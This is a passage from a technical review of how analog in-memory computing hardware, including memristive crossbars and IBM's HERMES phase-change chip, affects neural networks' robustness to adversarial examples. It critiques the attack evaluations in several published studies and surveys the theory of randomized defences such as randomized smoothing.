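Here $A^i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $\phi(x^{i-1})$ is the input that reaches it, and $\lVert A^i \rVert_F$ is the overall size of the weights. Random noise in the input grows in proportion to $\lVert A^i \rVert_F$, while a real input can grow by more or less than that. A small cushion therefore means that the layer amplifies noise more than real inputs. The adversarially trained networks had smaller cushions in their later layers, which have the most influence on the final scores.

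The crossbar's errors helped against PGD attacks only when the attacker's budget was larger than the one used in training. The results below are for a small network on CIFAR-10.

| Hardware and training budget | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 2/255 | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.2% |
| 64 by 64 crossbar, 2/255 | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
| Digital, 6/255 | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |

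The crossbar gained 11.59 points at the larger attack budget, the biggest gain under PGD. Tao and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing effects of the crossbar's errors. The errors always cause some wrong answers, but they also keep some adversarial images from fooling the crossbar. With a small attack budget, the network already classifies most of the images correctly, so only the first effect is visible.

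A designer could do better without the crossbar's errors, though. The digital network trained with a budget of 6/255 has almost the same accuracy without an attack as the crossbar in the row above it. Under the stronger attack it is 10 points more accurate, even though its attacker had exact gradients and the crossbar's attacker used the wrong arithmetic. On CIFAR-100, the digital network trained with 6/255 beat the crossbar network trained with 2/255 in all three tests.

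Tao and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect with random noise. They measured how far each layer's output on the crossbar differed from the exact result, then added Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread to a digital network. The gain peaked at 4.85 points, less than half of what the crossbar gave. They conclude that crossbars provide a robustness that arbitrary noise cannot. This is less encouraging for a defender than it sounds, because the random noise failed to reproduce the regular part of the error, which depends on the voltages and conductances, and an attacker can learn that part from the chip's design.

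Their tests with Square attack show how much an attack made without knowledge of the crossbar can understate the danger. With a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network kept 49.35% accuracy on the 64 by 64 crossbar, against 0.32% on digital hardware. Under PGD with the same budget, also without knowledge of the crossbar, it kept almost none. This is probably because Square attack stops as soon as the digital copy gives a wrong answer, like the attacker in the small crossbar who stopped at 0.34 V. Its images lie barely past the digital network's decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough for the crossbar to classify them correctly. PGD ran all 50 steps, and its images ended well past the boundary.

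### Training with simulated faults

Hardware-aware training can also make a network more robust to adversarial attacks. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025) studied crossbars in which 10% or 20% of the devices were stuck in their non-conducting state. At each training step, they switched off a new random selection of devices so that the network could not rely on any particular one. The network was small, with one hidden layer of 32 units, and classified pictures of clothing.

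With 20% of its devices stuck, the network trained in this way was more accurate than one trained normally, and it remained so as the attack grew stronger. The designer didn't need to know the exact number of faults. When 10% of the devices were stuck, training for 20% worked better than training for 10%.

The attacker in these tests assumed a network without faults. Joksas and colleagues justify this by noting that each chip has different stuck devices, and that finding them might take physical access or a more advanced attack. This is reasonable for a remote attacker but not for the chip's owner. The tests also used the weakest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method, which spends the full perturbation budget in a single step and so cannot correct its direction.

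Some of the benefit may still be real, because training with faults changes the weights themselves. Unlike an unknown error on the chip, this could make the network more robust even to an attacker who knows everything. Joksas and colleagues think training with faults works like adding noise during training, and cite earlier work on parametric noise injection as evidence that this helps. But the apparent gain from parametric noise injection disappeared when Popovic and colleagues attacked it with EOT. An iterative attack that used knowledge of which devices were stuck would show how much of the benefit remains.

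### Attacks that exploit faults

In the studies above, the chip's errors were an obstacle for the attacker. Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, used them as a weapon. Their attack, VADER, assumes an attacker who knows all the weights and can test the chip to find which devices deviate and by how much. It works as follows:

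1. Run ordinary PGD on the network as designed.
2. Calculate the gradient $g$ for the intended weights and the gradient $g'$ for the weights on the chip, and subtract them to get $g_d = g' - g$.
3. Choose the pixel where the difference is largest, and change it until the loss stops growing or the chip gives a wrong answer.
4. Repeat with more pixels, up to ten.

Because most weights are nearly correct, $g'$ and $g$ are almost the same, and subtracting them leaves only the effect of the deviations. In the small crossbar, they differ only for the first voltage, which drives the faulty device. An attack that follows this difference finds inputs on which the chip and the design disagree, but the chip's answer may still be correct. In that example, the fault favours the correct class, so magnifying its effect would favour that class even more.

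Lv and colleagues simulated resistive-memory chips running adversarially trained networks. The VADER attack succeeded almost every time, while PGD mostly failed. To check whether knowledge of the chip was responsible, they ran the same pixel changes using $g$ alone, which did only slightly better than PGD. This is a good control, but VADER's success rate isn't comparable with the PGD results of Roy or Tao, because VADER limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so it doesn't stay within a budget $\varepsilon$.

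Lv and colleagues also report that the errors weakened the network even before VADER. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary adversarial images was 49.68% on a graphics processor but 30.90% on the simulated chip, the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found. This gap may come from training rather than hardware. The chip's network had extra training to tolerate errors, and without an attack it scored 91.13%, against 85.11% for the graphics processor's network. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness, so the chip's network may have kept more accuracy and gained less robustness.

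Shang, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, examined an earlier form of this attack on handwritten digits. They point out that it could turn a black pixel white, which left visible gaps in the strokes. Accuracy was 60.5% when the attack could change ten pixels by any amount, and 69.4% when it could change 20 pixels by at most 0.2 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the limit for the 20 pixels to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 45.1%. All these changes were added to a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3.

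The attack worked without broken devices. Small random deviations in the conductances reduced accuracy to 49.4%, compared with 60.5% for devices stuck at one extreme. Finding these deviations takes longer because the attacker has to read every device and compare its conductance with the intended value, whereas standard memory tests quickly find stuck devices.

Shang and colleagues also tested attackers with wrong or incomplete information. An attacker who assumed that each weight was stored in a single device, when the chip used two, produced a weaker attack. With two devices, a fault sometimes changes nothing, for example when the device for negative values is stuck off and the weight is positive. An attacker who knew the faults in only some layers also produced a weaker attack. So errors in the attacker's model of one chip's faults do weaken the attack, as systematic errors did in the tests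 by Roy and colleagues.

The attacker may not need to measure every device. Faults in the first two layers did about as much damage as faults throughout the network, even though those layers held less than 1% of the weights. Shang and colleagues suggest that someone with the chip could heat the area that holds those layers to create faults there, then measure only the devices in that area, which would be about 100 times faster than testing the whole chip. They did this only in simulation, and the method assumes a chip with few faults elsewhere.

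VADER's images barely changed the internal values of the digital network, so a manufacturer who screened them on a software copy might see nothing unusual. Lv and colleagues recommend adversarial training that includes the actual device's deviations, and report that it resists VADER. The manufacturer would have to train separately for each chip, and again after its deviations change. Joksas and colleagues warn that programming the devices often needs special equipment, so if someone finds a weakness after the chips are sold, a recall may be the only remedy.

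## Attacks run on a physical phase-change chip

All of those studies simulated their crossbars. Lammie and colleagues attacked a real one, IBM's phase-change chip HERMES, and published the results in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. The chip was harder to fool than a digital version of the same network, even when the attacker could run candidate images on it and read the values inside. In slides for a talk that year, team member Le Gallo calls this "experimental proof" that networks on analog hardware are inherently more robust, and attributes the robustness to the devices' noise. The experiment is the strongest evidence so far for that view, but its attacks had weaknesses, some of which help a noisy chip more than a digital one.

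### One network on five platforms

The network was a small classifier for CIFAR-10. The team trained it in exact arithmetic, then retrained it with random noise on the weights, using a noise level taken from measurements of the hardware. They compared five versions:

| Platform | Weights | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software | Original | 88.42% |
| Exact software | Retrained with noise | 87.80% |
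| Digital accelerator (simulated) | Retrained, rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% |
| HERMES (simulated) | Retrained | 84.85% |
| HERMES (physical chip) | Retrained | 84.31% |

The digital accelerator is about as precise as HERMES, but its rounding errors are the same on every run, so an attacker can predict them. The simulated HERMES draws its programming error, read noise and output noise from distributions that the team fitted to measurements of the chip.

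The physical chip was 4.11 points less accurate than the original network. In an earlier test by Le Gallo and colleagues, a different CIFAR-10 network lost less than one point on HERMES. Lammie and colleagues found that robustness rises with noise, so a network better suited to the chip might gain less robustness.

The team used PGD, Square attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few pixels. They included Square attack and OnePixel because neither uses gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop them. This is a useful check, but both attacks choose between candidate changes by comparing scores, and noise makes those comparisons less reliable.

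Under all three attacks, the original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network, the digital accelerator and the physical chip. Lammie and colleagues present these results as curves and tabulate rates only for exact software, where a two-step PGD attack fooled the fully trained network 85.34% of the time and a OnePixel attack on three pixels fooled it 64.81% of the time.

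The team used a weaker attack on the physical chip than on the other platforms. They made the chip's adversarial images on the simulated HERMES and then transferred them, whereas they attacked every other platform with images made on that platform. But the simulated HERMES was about as robust as the chip even when attacked directly, so the transfer explains little of the chip's robustness.

### How the team measured success

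Lammie and colleagues attacked the software network at several stages of its training to check that attack success rate, which ignores images misclassified before the attack, can be used to compare platforms of different accuracy. The success rate of PGD stayed between 85% and 87% as the network's accuracy rose from 64.46% to 88.39%. This suggests that differences in accuracy do not distort the comparison, but the network had no noise, so the check did not cover the effect of noise.

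Noise affects the measure in two opposing ways. It makes the chip look slightly more robust by causing it to misclassify some borderline images before any attack, which removes the easiest targets from the count. Suppose software classifies 884 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools 500 of them, or 56.6%. If the chip misclassifies 41 of those 500 before the attack, and the attack fools the other 459 of the remaining 843, the rate is 54.4%. Noise can also make the chip look less robust, because the chip may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next even without an attack. If the second run is the one under attack, the error counts as a success for the attacker.

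The team ran each test on noisy hardware ten times and averaged the results. The average estimates how often an altered image fools the chip on one try, but an attacker may get several tries. If an image fools the chip on 40% of runs and the noise is independent each time, five tries produce at least one wrong answer 92% of the time. One wrong answer is enough to open a face-recognition lock, though probably not to mislead a car that photographs a sign many times. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes the broader criticism that evaluators cannot tell from a low success rate why an attack failed.

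The curves have a more serious problem. For each attack, the team varied the number of steps and the strength (the perturbation budget or the number of pixels), which gave a grid of success rates for each platform. To compare platforms, they drew a straight line across the grid from the weakest settings to the strongest and plotted the success rate along it to indicate average behaviour.

Attacks with smaller budgets also get fewer steps, and only the largest budget gets the full number. A low success rate at a small budget could therefore mean that the network is robust or that the attack stopped too early. Stopping too early is more likely on noisy platforms, because an attack with noisy gradients needs more steps to make the same progress. Giving every budget the maximum number of steps would remove the ambiguity, and the team's grids should already contain most of those results.

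A claim about robustness concerns the best attack available, so an average over attack settings is also the wrong quantity to support it. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to record, for each image, whether any of the attacks succeeded. If PGD fools the chip on 60 of 100 images, Square attack on 50, and both on the same 40, then at least one attack succeeds on 70. They add that this only makes sense for attacks under the same threat model. PGD and Square attack both limit the change to each input value, so a tester could combine them, but OnePixel limits the number of pixels changed and needs a separate result.

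### Default settings

Lammie and colleagues generated the images with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, and left every setting except the number of steps and the attack strength at its default. According to the library's current documentation, its PGD implementation by default moves each input value by 0.1 per step and starts from the original image, with no random restarts. It has no option for averaging gradients over noise.

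Whether the default step of 0.1 is sensible depends on the scale of the images, and the only PGD budget in the team's tables is "2", with no unit. If that means 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the step is more than 12 times the whole budget. Each step would then push every input value to one edge of its permitted range, overwriting the effect of earlier steps.

That would do little harm to an attack on digital hardware, where the last gradient is exact, but it would seriously weaken one on noisy hardware. In the earlier example, taking many small steps raised the chance of moving an input value the right way from 54% to about 94%. With oversized steps, the chance stays at 54% however many steps the attacker takes. The chip would then look more robust than the digital accelerator even if both were equally easy to fool.

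If the budget of 2 is instead in the same units as the step, two steps of 0.1 use only a tenth of it. The attack would be too weak on every platform and would not obviously favour the chip. Either way, the default step does not suit the budget, and a tester could resolve the question with little effort by trying several step sizes.

### Which noise protects

To find the source of the protection, Lammie and colleagues made four versions of the simulated HERMES, each with only one kind of random noise. They added the noise to either the weights or the output of each column, and either fixed it once, like programming error, or redrew it during operation, like read noise. They set the strength of each kind so that accuracy was 5 points below that of the original network, so that no kind would protect better merely because there was more of it. They then ran PGD against all four versions.

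Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did. Lammie and colleagues suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise is the same size for any input. In the small crossbar, an error of 1 microsiemens in $G_{12}$ changes the second current by 0.3 microamperes when the first voltage is 0.3 V, but has no effect when that voltage is zero. Output noise of 0.3 microamperes would be present in both cases. In another simulation, which mixed the two kinds of noise while keeping the loss of accuracy the same, the attack succeeded more often as the share of weight noise grew.

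They conclude that the type of noise (whether its effect depends on the input) and its strength matter most, and that its location has a negligible influence. But the experiment cannot separate type from location, because all the noise on the weights depended on the input and none of the noise on the outputs did.

Some of the output noise may also be predictable on a real chip. The simulated output noise represents random amplifier noise and small effects, such as voltage loss along the wires, that the team approximated as random. Voltage loss is systematic, so an attacker with a better model of the circuit could calculate it.

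The attack success rate was the same whether the noise was fixed or resampled. This is evidence against the view that the chip resists attack because it is unpredictable. A network with fixed noise is an ordinary network with slightly different weights or outputs, and an attacker who knows the differences can attack it like any other.

Lammie and colleagues repeated each test ten times, but they don't say whether they drew new fixed errors each time, after making the adversarial images. If they did, the attacker prepared the images for one chip and the team tested them on another. Fixed and fresh noise should then protect equally well, because in both cases the errors during the test differ from those the attacker saw. The protection from fixed noise would come from the attacker not knowing the target's errors, which an attacker could learn by measuring the target. If the fixed errors stayed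 the same throughout, the attacker had an exact copy of the target and still did worse, which would be much better evidence of real robustness.

The protection also grew as accuracy fell. With fresh weight noise alone, the simulation was as robust as the chip only when the noise lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Noise that lowered it by 1 or 2.5 points still helped, but much less. Simulated drift had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week, while robustness tended to rise.

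### Attacking through the chip

Lammie and colleagues also ran hardware-in-the-loop attacks on the physical chip, using PGD and OnePixel. The PGD attack worked as follows:

1. Run the current version of the image on the chip and store the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
2. Recover the weights of each crossbar by fitting them to the results of 2,000 multiplications with random inputs.
3. Build a proxy model in software and overwrite its weights, layer inputs and scores with the values from the chip.
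4. Calculate the gradient through the proxy model in exact arithmetic, ignoring the rounding in the converters.
5. Change the image by one PGD step and run it on the chip again.

OnePixel needed only the scores. Because the attacks were slow, the team used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, with 100 from each class.

Images made in this way fooled the chip more often than images made on the simulated HERMES. The first comparison, in which the attacker had only the simulation, had therefore overstated the chip's robustness. But even the attacks made through the chip succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator. Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation, where an attacker who knew the crossbar removed most, but not all, of its apparent advantage.

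This test gives the attacker about as much access as a threat model can. The attacker sees every layer's inputs, knows the effective weights to within a small error and can query the chip freely. But the search was less thorough, so the remaining gap is not good evidence that fewer images within the budget fool the chip.

### Gradients from a single run

The attack search was probably not thorough enough for noisy hardware. Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over repeated runs, the standard remedy for noise, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the proxy model used layer inputs and scores from a single run of the chip, including that run's noise.

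The gradient was less noisy than this may suggest, because each set of weights was recovered from 2,000 noisy multiplications, and the fit removes much of the read noise from the weights. The stored layer inputs are still noisy, which can change which internal values are above zero and therefore which paths the gradient follows. How much this weakened the attack is unknown, but an attacker could find out by running each image 10 or 20 times per step and averaging the gradients.

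Running the same image 20 times would take much less than 20 times as long as running it once. The chip has a pipeline, in which one image enters the first layers while earlier images are still passing through the later ones. Lammie and colleagues point out that an attack normally cannot use this pipeline, because the attacker must wait for each answer before choosing the next image. Repeated runs of the same image do not have to wait for one another, so they could fill the pipeline. An attacker could also fill it by working on several images at once.

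An attacker could use even fewer resources by running the recovered weights in the simulated HERMES, adding read noise drawn from its known distribution, and averaging hundreds of gradients in software before testing the finished image on the chip. The team had everything needed for this attack.

OnePixel provides some independent evidence of the chip's robustness, since it uses no gradients and the chip still did better than the digital accelerator. But the attack compares two candidate changes and keeps the one that lowers the correct class's score more. When the difference is smaller than the noise in one run, it will often keep the worse change. Averaging the scores over several runs would help the attack here too.

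Earlier randomised defences are one reason to require these tests. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reports that BaRT's original evaluation, which relied on approximate gradients, put its robust accuracy at 24 times that of adversarial training. Any overestimate for HERMES may be smaller, because its reported advantage is more modest and its attacker had much better gradients.

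The choice of test images adds more uncertainty. At 84.31% accuracy, about 840 of the 1,000 test images count towards the attack success rate, so its standard error is up to 1.7 percentage points. Repeating the test ten times on the same images reduces the effect of the chip's noise but not this error. Lammie and colleagues report that attacks made and tested on the simulated HERMES were "marginally less effective" than those through the physical chip, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

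None of the related studies from 2025 repeated the experiment on a physical chip. Joksas and colleagues worked in simulation, and Lu and colleagues tested altered weights instead of altered images. A test on a second HERMES chip would also be useful, because Lammie and colleagues state that adversarial images are specific to one chip but do not report testing images made on one physical chip on another.

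### Larger networks in simulation

To test whether the effect extends beyond small image classifiers, the team simulated two larger networks. One classified photographs of plants and animals into 10,000 species. Its accuracy was 60.09% in exact software and 57.66% on the simulated chip. The simulated chip was again the hardest platform to fool under all three attacks.

The other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, far more than the 4.2 million weights HERMES can hold. Its task was to classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Without an attack, it was right 86.20% of the time in exact software, 82.69% on the digital accelerator and 81.96% on the simulated chip. The attack used gradients to search for a probability distribution over altered texts, with a penalty for changing the meaning. The simulated chip was again more robust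 than the other platforms over a range of settings.

This is weaker evidence than the image tests because no physical measurement supports it at this scale and the attack sometimes changed the meaning of the text. In one example, the first sentence asks whether someone wants to see historic sights and tour museums and art galleries, and the second rephrases the same question. The attack turned the first into "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" A network that no longer finds the second sentence implied by the first is not clearly wrong. Such cases inflate the attack's success rate on every platform, so they do not by themselves explain the chip's advantage, but they make it unclear what the platforms differ in.

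### Protection at no extra cost

Lammie and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated defences may work better than analog noise, but they defend it partly on practical grounds. Besides hindering attackers who lack access or want to fool many chips, the noise is already present in hardware that people would buy for its energy efficiency, and it requires no change to the usual training or deployment. They say that adversarial training, the most effective alternative, takes too much computation for practical use.

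If a company has already accepted the chip's lower accuracy in return for energy savings, even a small gain in robustness is a bonus. But that gain would be a poor reason to choose an analog chip or to leave out another defence. Adversarial training requires a lot of extra computation when the developer trains the network, but none when the network runs. Lammie and colleagues also note that attackers have broken heuristic defences by adapting to them. Until someone attacks the chip with averaged gradients and suitable step sizes, its noise counts as a heuristic defence too.

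They expect the protection to shrink as devices and circuits improve, and engineers are working on both. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to reduce the errors, including splitting each weight across several devices, error-correcting codes, and using a more precise processor to refine an analog result step by step. Other engineers are changing the device itself. The phase-change cell in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* has less active material than usual and connects it to a conducting liner, which helps suppress drift and read noise.

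Lammie and colleagues suggest that designers of future analog chips could consider which noise sources are present, how strong they are and where they act, and that designers of other accelerators could add such noise deliberately. Designers who add noise would give up some accuracy for protection against attacks.

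## Whether randomness itself protects

Adding noise on purpose makes sense only if it still helps against an attacker who knows everything about the noise's distribution except the value of the next draw. It is fair to assume the attacker lacks that value. How much protection the noise gives depends partly on how testers count an altered image that fools the chip on some runs but not others.

### Three ways to score a noisy classifier

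Let $p(x')$ be the probability, over the noise, that a chip classifies the altered input $x'$ correctly. Theorists usually score a random classifier by its average over draws. The attacker picks the permitted input with the lowest $p$, and robust accuracy is

$$A_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'} p(x')\right].$$

A tester can instead run each finished image once and count the correct answers. This estimates the same quantity with some extra scatter, provided the run is new and not one made during the attack's search. Suppose noise alone makes the chip wrong on 2% of runs. If an attack tries 100 candidate images, there is an 87% chance that the chip will get at least one wrong, but it will get that image wrong again only 2% of the time.

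The strictest score requires a correct answer on every one of $N$ tries. If the noise is independent each time, it is

$$A_N = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'} p(x')^N\right].$$

An analog chip that classifies each altered image correctly with probability 0.95 has the same average accuracy as a digital processor that classifies 95% of the altered images correctly every time. But if the attacker can submit each image 20 times and needs only one error, the chip's accuracy falls to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, while the processor's stays at 95%.

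### Trying again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue against random defences in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). An attacker can send the same image repeatedly until one attempt succeeds, and needs to see only the winning label. They call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

The experiment compared randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, with a version that adds the same noise patterns every time. On CIFAR-10 images, the random version became less accurate as the number of tries grew and did worse than the fixed one, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. These were ordinary test images, so the experiment shows how random errors accumulate without a clever attack.

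The argument applies only if the attacker can retry many times and needs just one error. A filter that checks uploaded pictures may allow thousands of attempts, but a lock may shut after five. If it resists each attempt with probability 0.95, it resists all five with probability 0.77. One error is not enough against a camera that takes a majority vote over 31 frames. If the noise in each frame is independent and each frame is right 95% of the time, the vote will almost never be wrong. But voting can also help the attacker. If the attack lowers each frame's probability of being right to 40%, the vote is right only about 13% of the time.

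When noise is fixed at programming, an attacker gains from trying more chips but not from retrying on the same one. Suppose an altered image fools 5% of the chips of some model because of their programming errors. Apart from the effect of read noise, it either always or never works on a given chip, so sending it 20 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker who can reach 20 chips still gets 20 independent attempts, and the chance that the image fools none of them is again 0.36. Slow fluctuations in phase-change devices fall between fixed noise and noise that changes with every read, because a retry a millisecond later meets nearly the same noise, while a retry the next day may not.

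### Random defences and their fixed copies

An attacker cannot tailor an image to fresh noise, which gives the defender one advantage. To see how much this matters, Lucas and colleagues took three published random defences, fixed the noise in each, and ran PGD against both versions. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. For a defence that uses a trained energy model to nudge a noisy image back towards ordinary images, their robustness was nearly identical. Fixed and fresh noise also protected equally in the IBM simulations.

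The result for the third defence, a diffusion purifier, is awkward for their argument.

| Noise patterns | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Fresh every time | 88% |
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |

Rotating three patterns gave the same result as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version kept 76% of the robustness, and conclude that most of it must come from the purification. That seems right, but a loss of 21 points is large enough to matter.

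The 88% could mean that images which fool the purifier under one pattern tend to fail under the other, which would be real protection, or that PGD stalled because the gradient changed with the pattern from one step to the next. Averaging the gradients over both patterns at every step would help distinguish these explanations, but Lucas and colleagues don't report trying it. PGD probably missed some images that would have fooled the purifier, which would account for at least part of the 88%. Yuezhang and Wei later cut a diffusion purifier's published robust accuracy by about a third by averaging full gradients over the noise.

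Alternating between two patterns would not stop a persistent attacker, who could prepare an image against one pattern and send it twice so that the pattern comes up at least once. If the two patterns are equally strong, this brings the 83% back to about 67%. Fresh noise doesn't have this weakness, because the exact pattern never returns.

A defender can also draw the noise several times in advance and classify every input by a majority vote over those fixed draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that the resulting deterministic classifier is, with high probability, about as robust as the random one. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks considered. On analog hardware, the designer could store the same network in several sets of crossbars, each with its own programming errors, and take a majority vote of their outputs. That would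 multiply the area and energy used, and saving these is the reason for using analog hardware.

### The case from game theory

Fresh noise helps most when different draws have different weak points. For example, a defender might have two networks and face an attacker who can change two input values by a combined length of at most 1. Network A fails if the first value rises by more than 0.8, and network B fails if the second does. The attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same input, because fooling both would take a combined length of at least 1.13. A defender who always uses the same network therefore always loses. If the defender instead picks a network by coin toss for each input, no attack works more than half the time.

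Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching-penny configuration, after a simple guessing game, and calculate exactly how much it is worth. Let $R$ be the error rate under the best attack, averaged over draws. If $h$ is the network that results from one draw of the noise, then

$$R(\text{random}) = \mathbb{E}_h[R(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)].$$

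For each input, $\pi$ is the share of draws that the attacker could fool by choosing a separate altered input for each draw, minus the largest share that a single altered input fools. In the example, the attacker could fool every draw separately but at most half of them with one altered input, so $\pi = 1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. The attacker knows everything except the next draw, and the result covers noise on the weights.

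Since $\pi$ is never negative, fresh noise protects at least as well on average as a fixed draw that the attacker knows, but it may protect no better. If the noise only moves the decision boundary in or out, one altered input can fool every vulnerable draw, and $\pi$ is zero. The small crossbar behaves like this, since 0.35 V and 0.15 V fool both the exact version and the faulty one. Nobody seems to have measured $\pi$ for the read noise of a real chip, although a simulator could estimate it.

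Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters* that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against the worst-case attack. They find the best attack on the original classifier, build a second classifier that answers correctly under that attack, and use the second one for a random share of the inputs. In their example, an attacker can fool a simple classifier on eight points, and adversarial training reduces this to seven. An even mixture reduces it to an average of 6.5, because two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time.

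The theorem assumes that attackers are penalized for attacking. In one version, the penalty applies to each altered input and is larger than the share of inputs sent to the second classifier, so an attack that fools only that classifier is not worth making. This assumption could fit an attacker who risks detection, but not one who is experimenting on their own device.

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The mixture kept 55% accuracy under PGD, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network, but the 55% seems too high. The mixture used an adversarially trained network for 80% of its inputs. If that network was as robust as the one in the comparison, an attacker who targeted it alone would reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most $0.8 \times 42\% + 20\%$, or 53.6%, even if the other network made no errors. So the attack they used was apparently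 weaker than attacking the adversarially trained network alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain how this can happen. PGD followed the average gradient of the two networks, as EOT recommends. In the example with networks A and B, the average gradient points diagonally, so the attacker raises both values by 0.71 and fools neither network. Using the whole budget on one value would have worked half the time. Their attack goes through the networks one by one, adds a change aimed at each, and keeps it if average accuracy doesn't rise. Against it, the mixture lost its advantage of about 15 points and did worse than a single adversarially trained network on all five network designs they show.

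This caution applies to EOT as well as to mixtures. The problem is probably milder on an analog chip, because the draws are slight variations of one network and their gradients should mostly point in similar directions.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with only two classes, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one at least as robust on average, so randomness is unnecessary in principle. The deterministic classifier answers "class 1" if the random one would do so with a frequency above some threshold. A chip could approximate this by running each input many times, but the best threshold isn't necessarily one half. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an example in which averaging the scores of two classifiers is worse than using either alone.

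The proof fails for more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) describes five inputs arranged in a ring, each from a different class. An attacker can alter any two neighbours to make them identical. A deterministic classifier must give that shared input a single label, so under attack it can reliably classify at most one of each pair of neighbours, and at most two of the five inputs overall. A random classifier can give each of the two possible labels half the time, so it is right at least half the time on every input, which raises robust accuracy from 40% to 50%.

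For some specially constructed data, a random classifier's advantage over a deterministic one approaches 50 percentage points. No one knows whether photographs have this kind of structure, and even if they do, a chip's read noise would not automatically produce the right probabilities. The advantage also disappears in the ring example if the attacker may try twice, because the random classifier then withstands the attack only 25% of the time, while the deterministic one still does so 40% of the time.

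### Noise that comes with a proof

In one defence, noise does lead to a guarantee that no attack can break. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

In words, $g$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value and returns the class that $f$ gives most often. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, then no change to the input with overall length below

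$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is $0.125 \times 2.56$, or 0.32. An attacker could change each of 100 colour values by almost 8/255 without changing the predicted class. If they changed all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the guarantee would cover only about 1.5/255 per value.

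The proof works by finding the worst possible $f$. Altering the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The classifier that loses the most votes from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and even there the top class keeps a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.2 reduces the share from 90% to 68% at worst. The worst-case share falls to 50% at a length of 0.32, where the guarantee ends.

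Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a statistical lower bound on $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is at most about $4\sigma$. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a network that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a network that was 44% accurate without an attack.

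The protection comes from the vote, not from the attacker not knowing the next noise draw. The ideal $g$ is deterministic because it always returns the most frequent answer, and the guarantee holds even for an attacker who knows $f$ and $\sigma$. A single noisy run of $f$ has no such certificate. The proof still requires fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate no longer holds if the defender reuses a known set of noise patterns, since an attacker can optimise against them. Their PGD attack gained almost nothing from doing this, so reused noise may still be robust, but without a proof.

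### What hardware noise would have to supply

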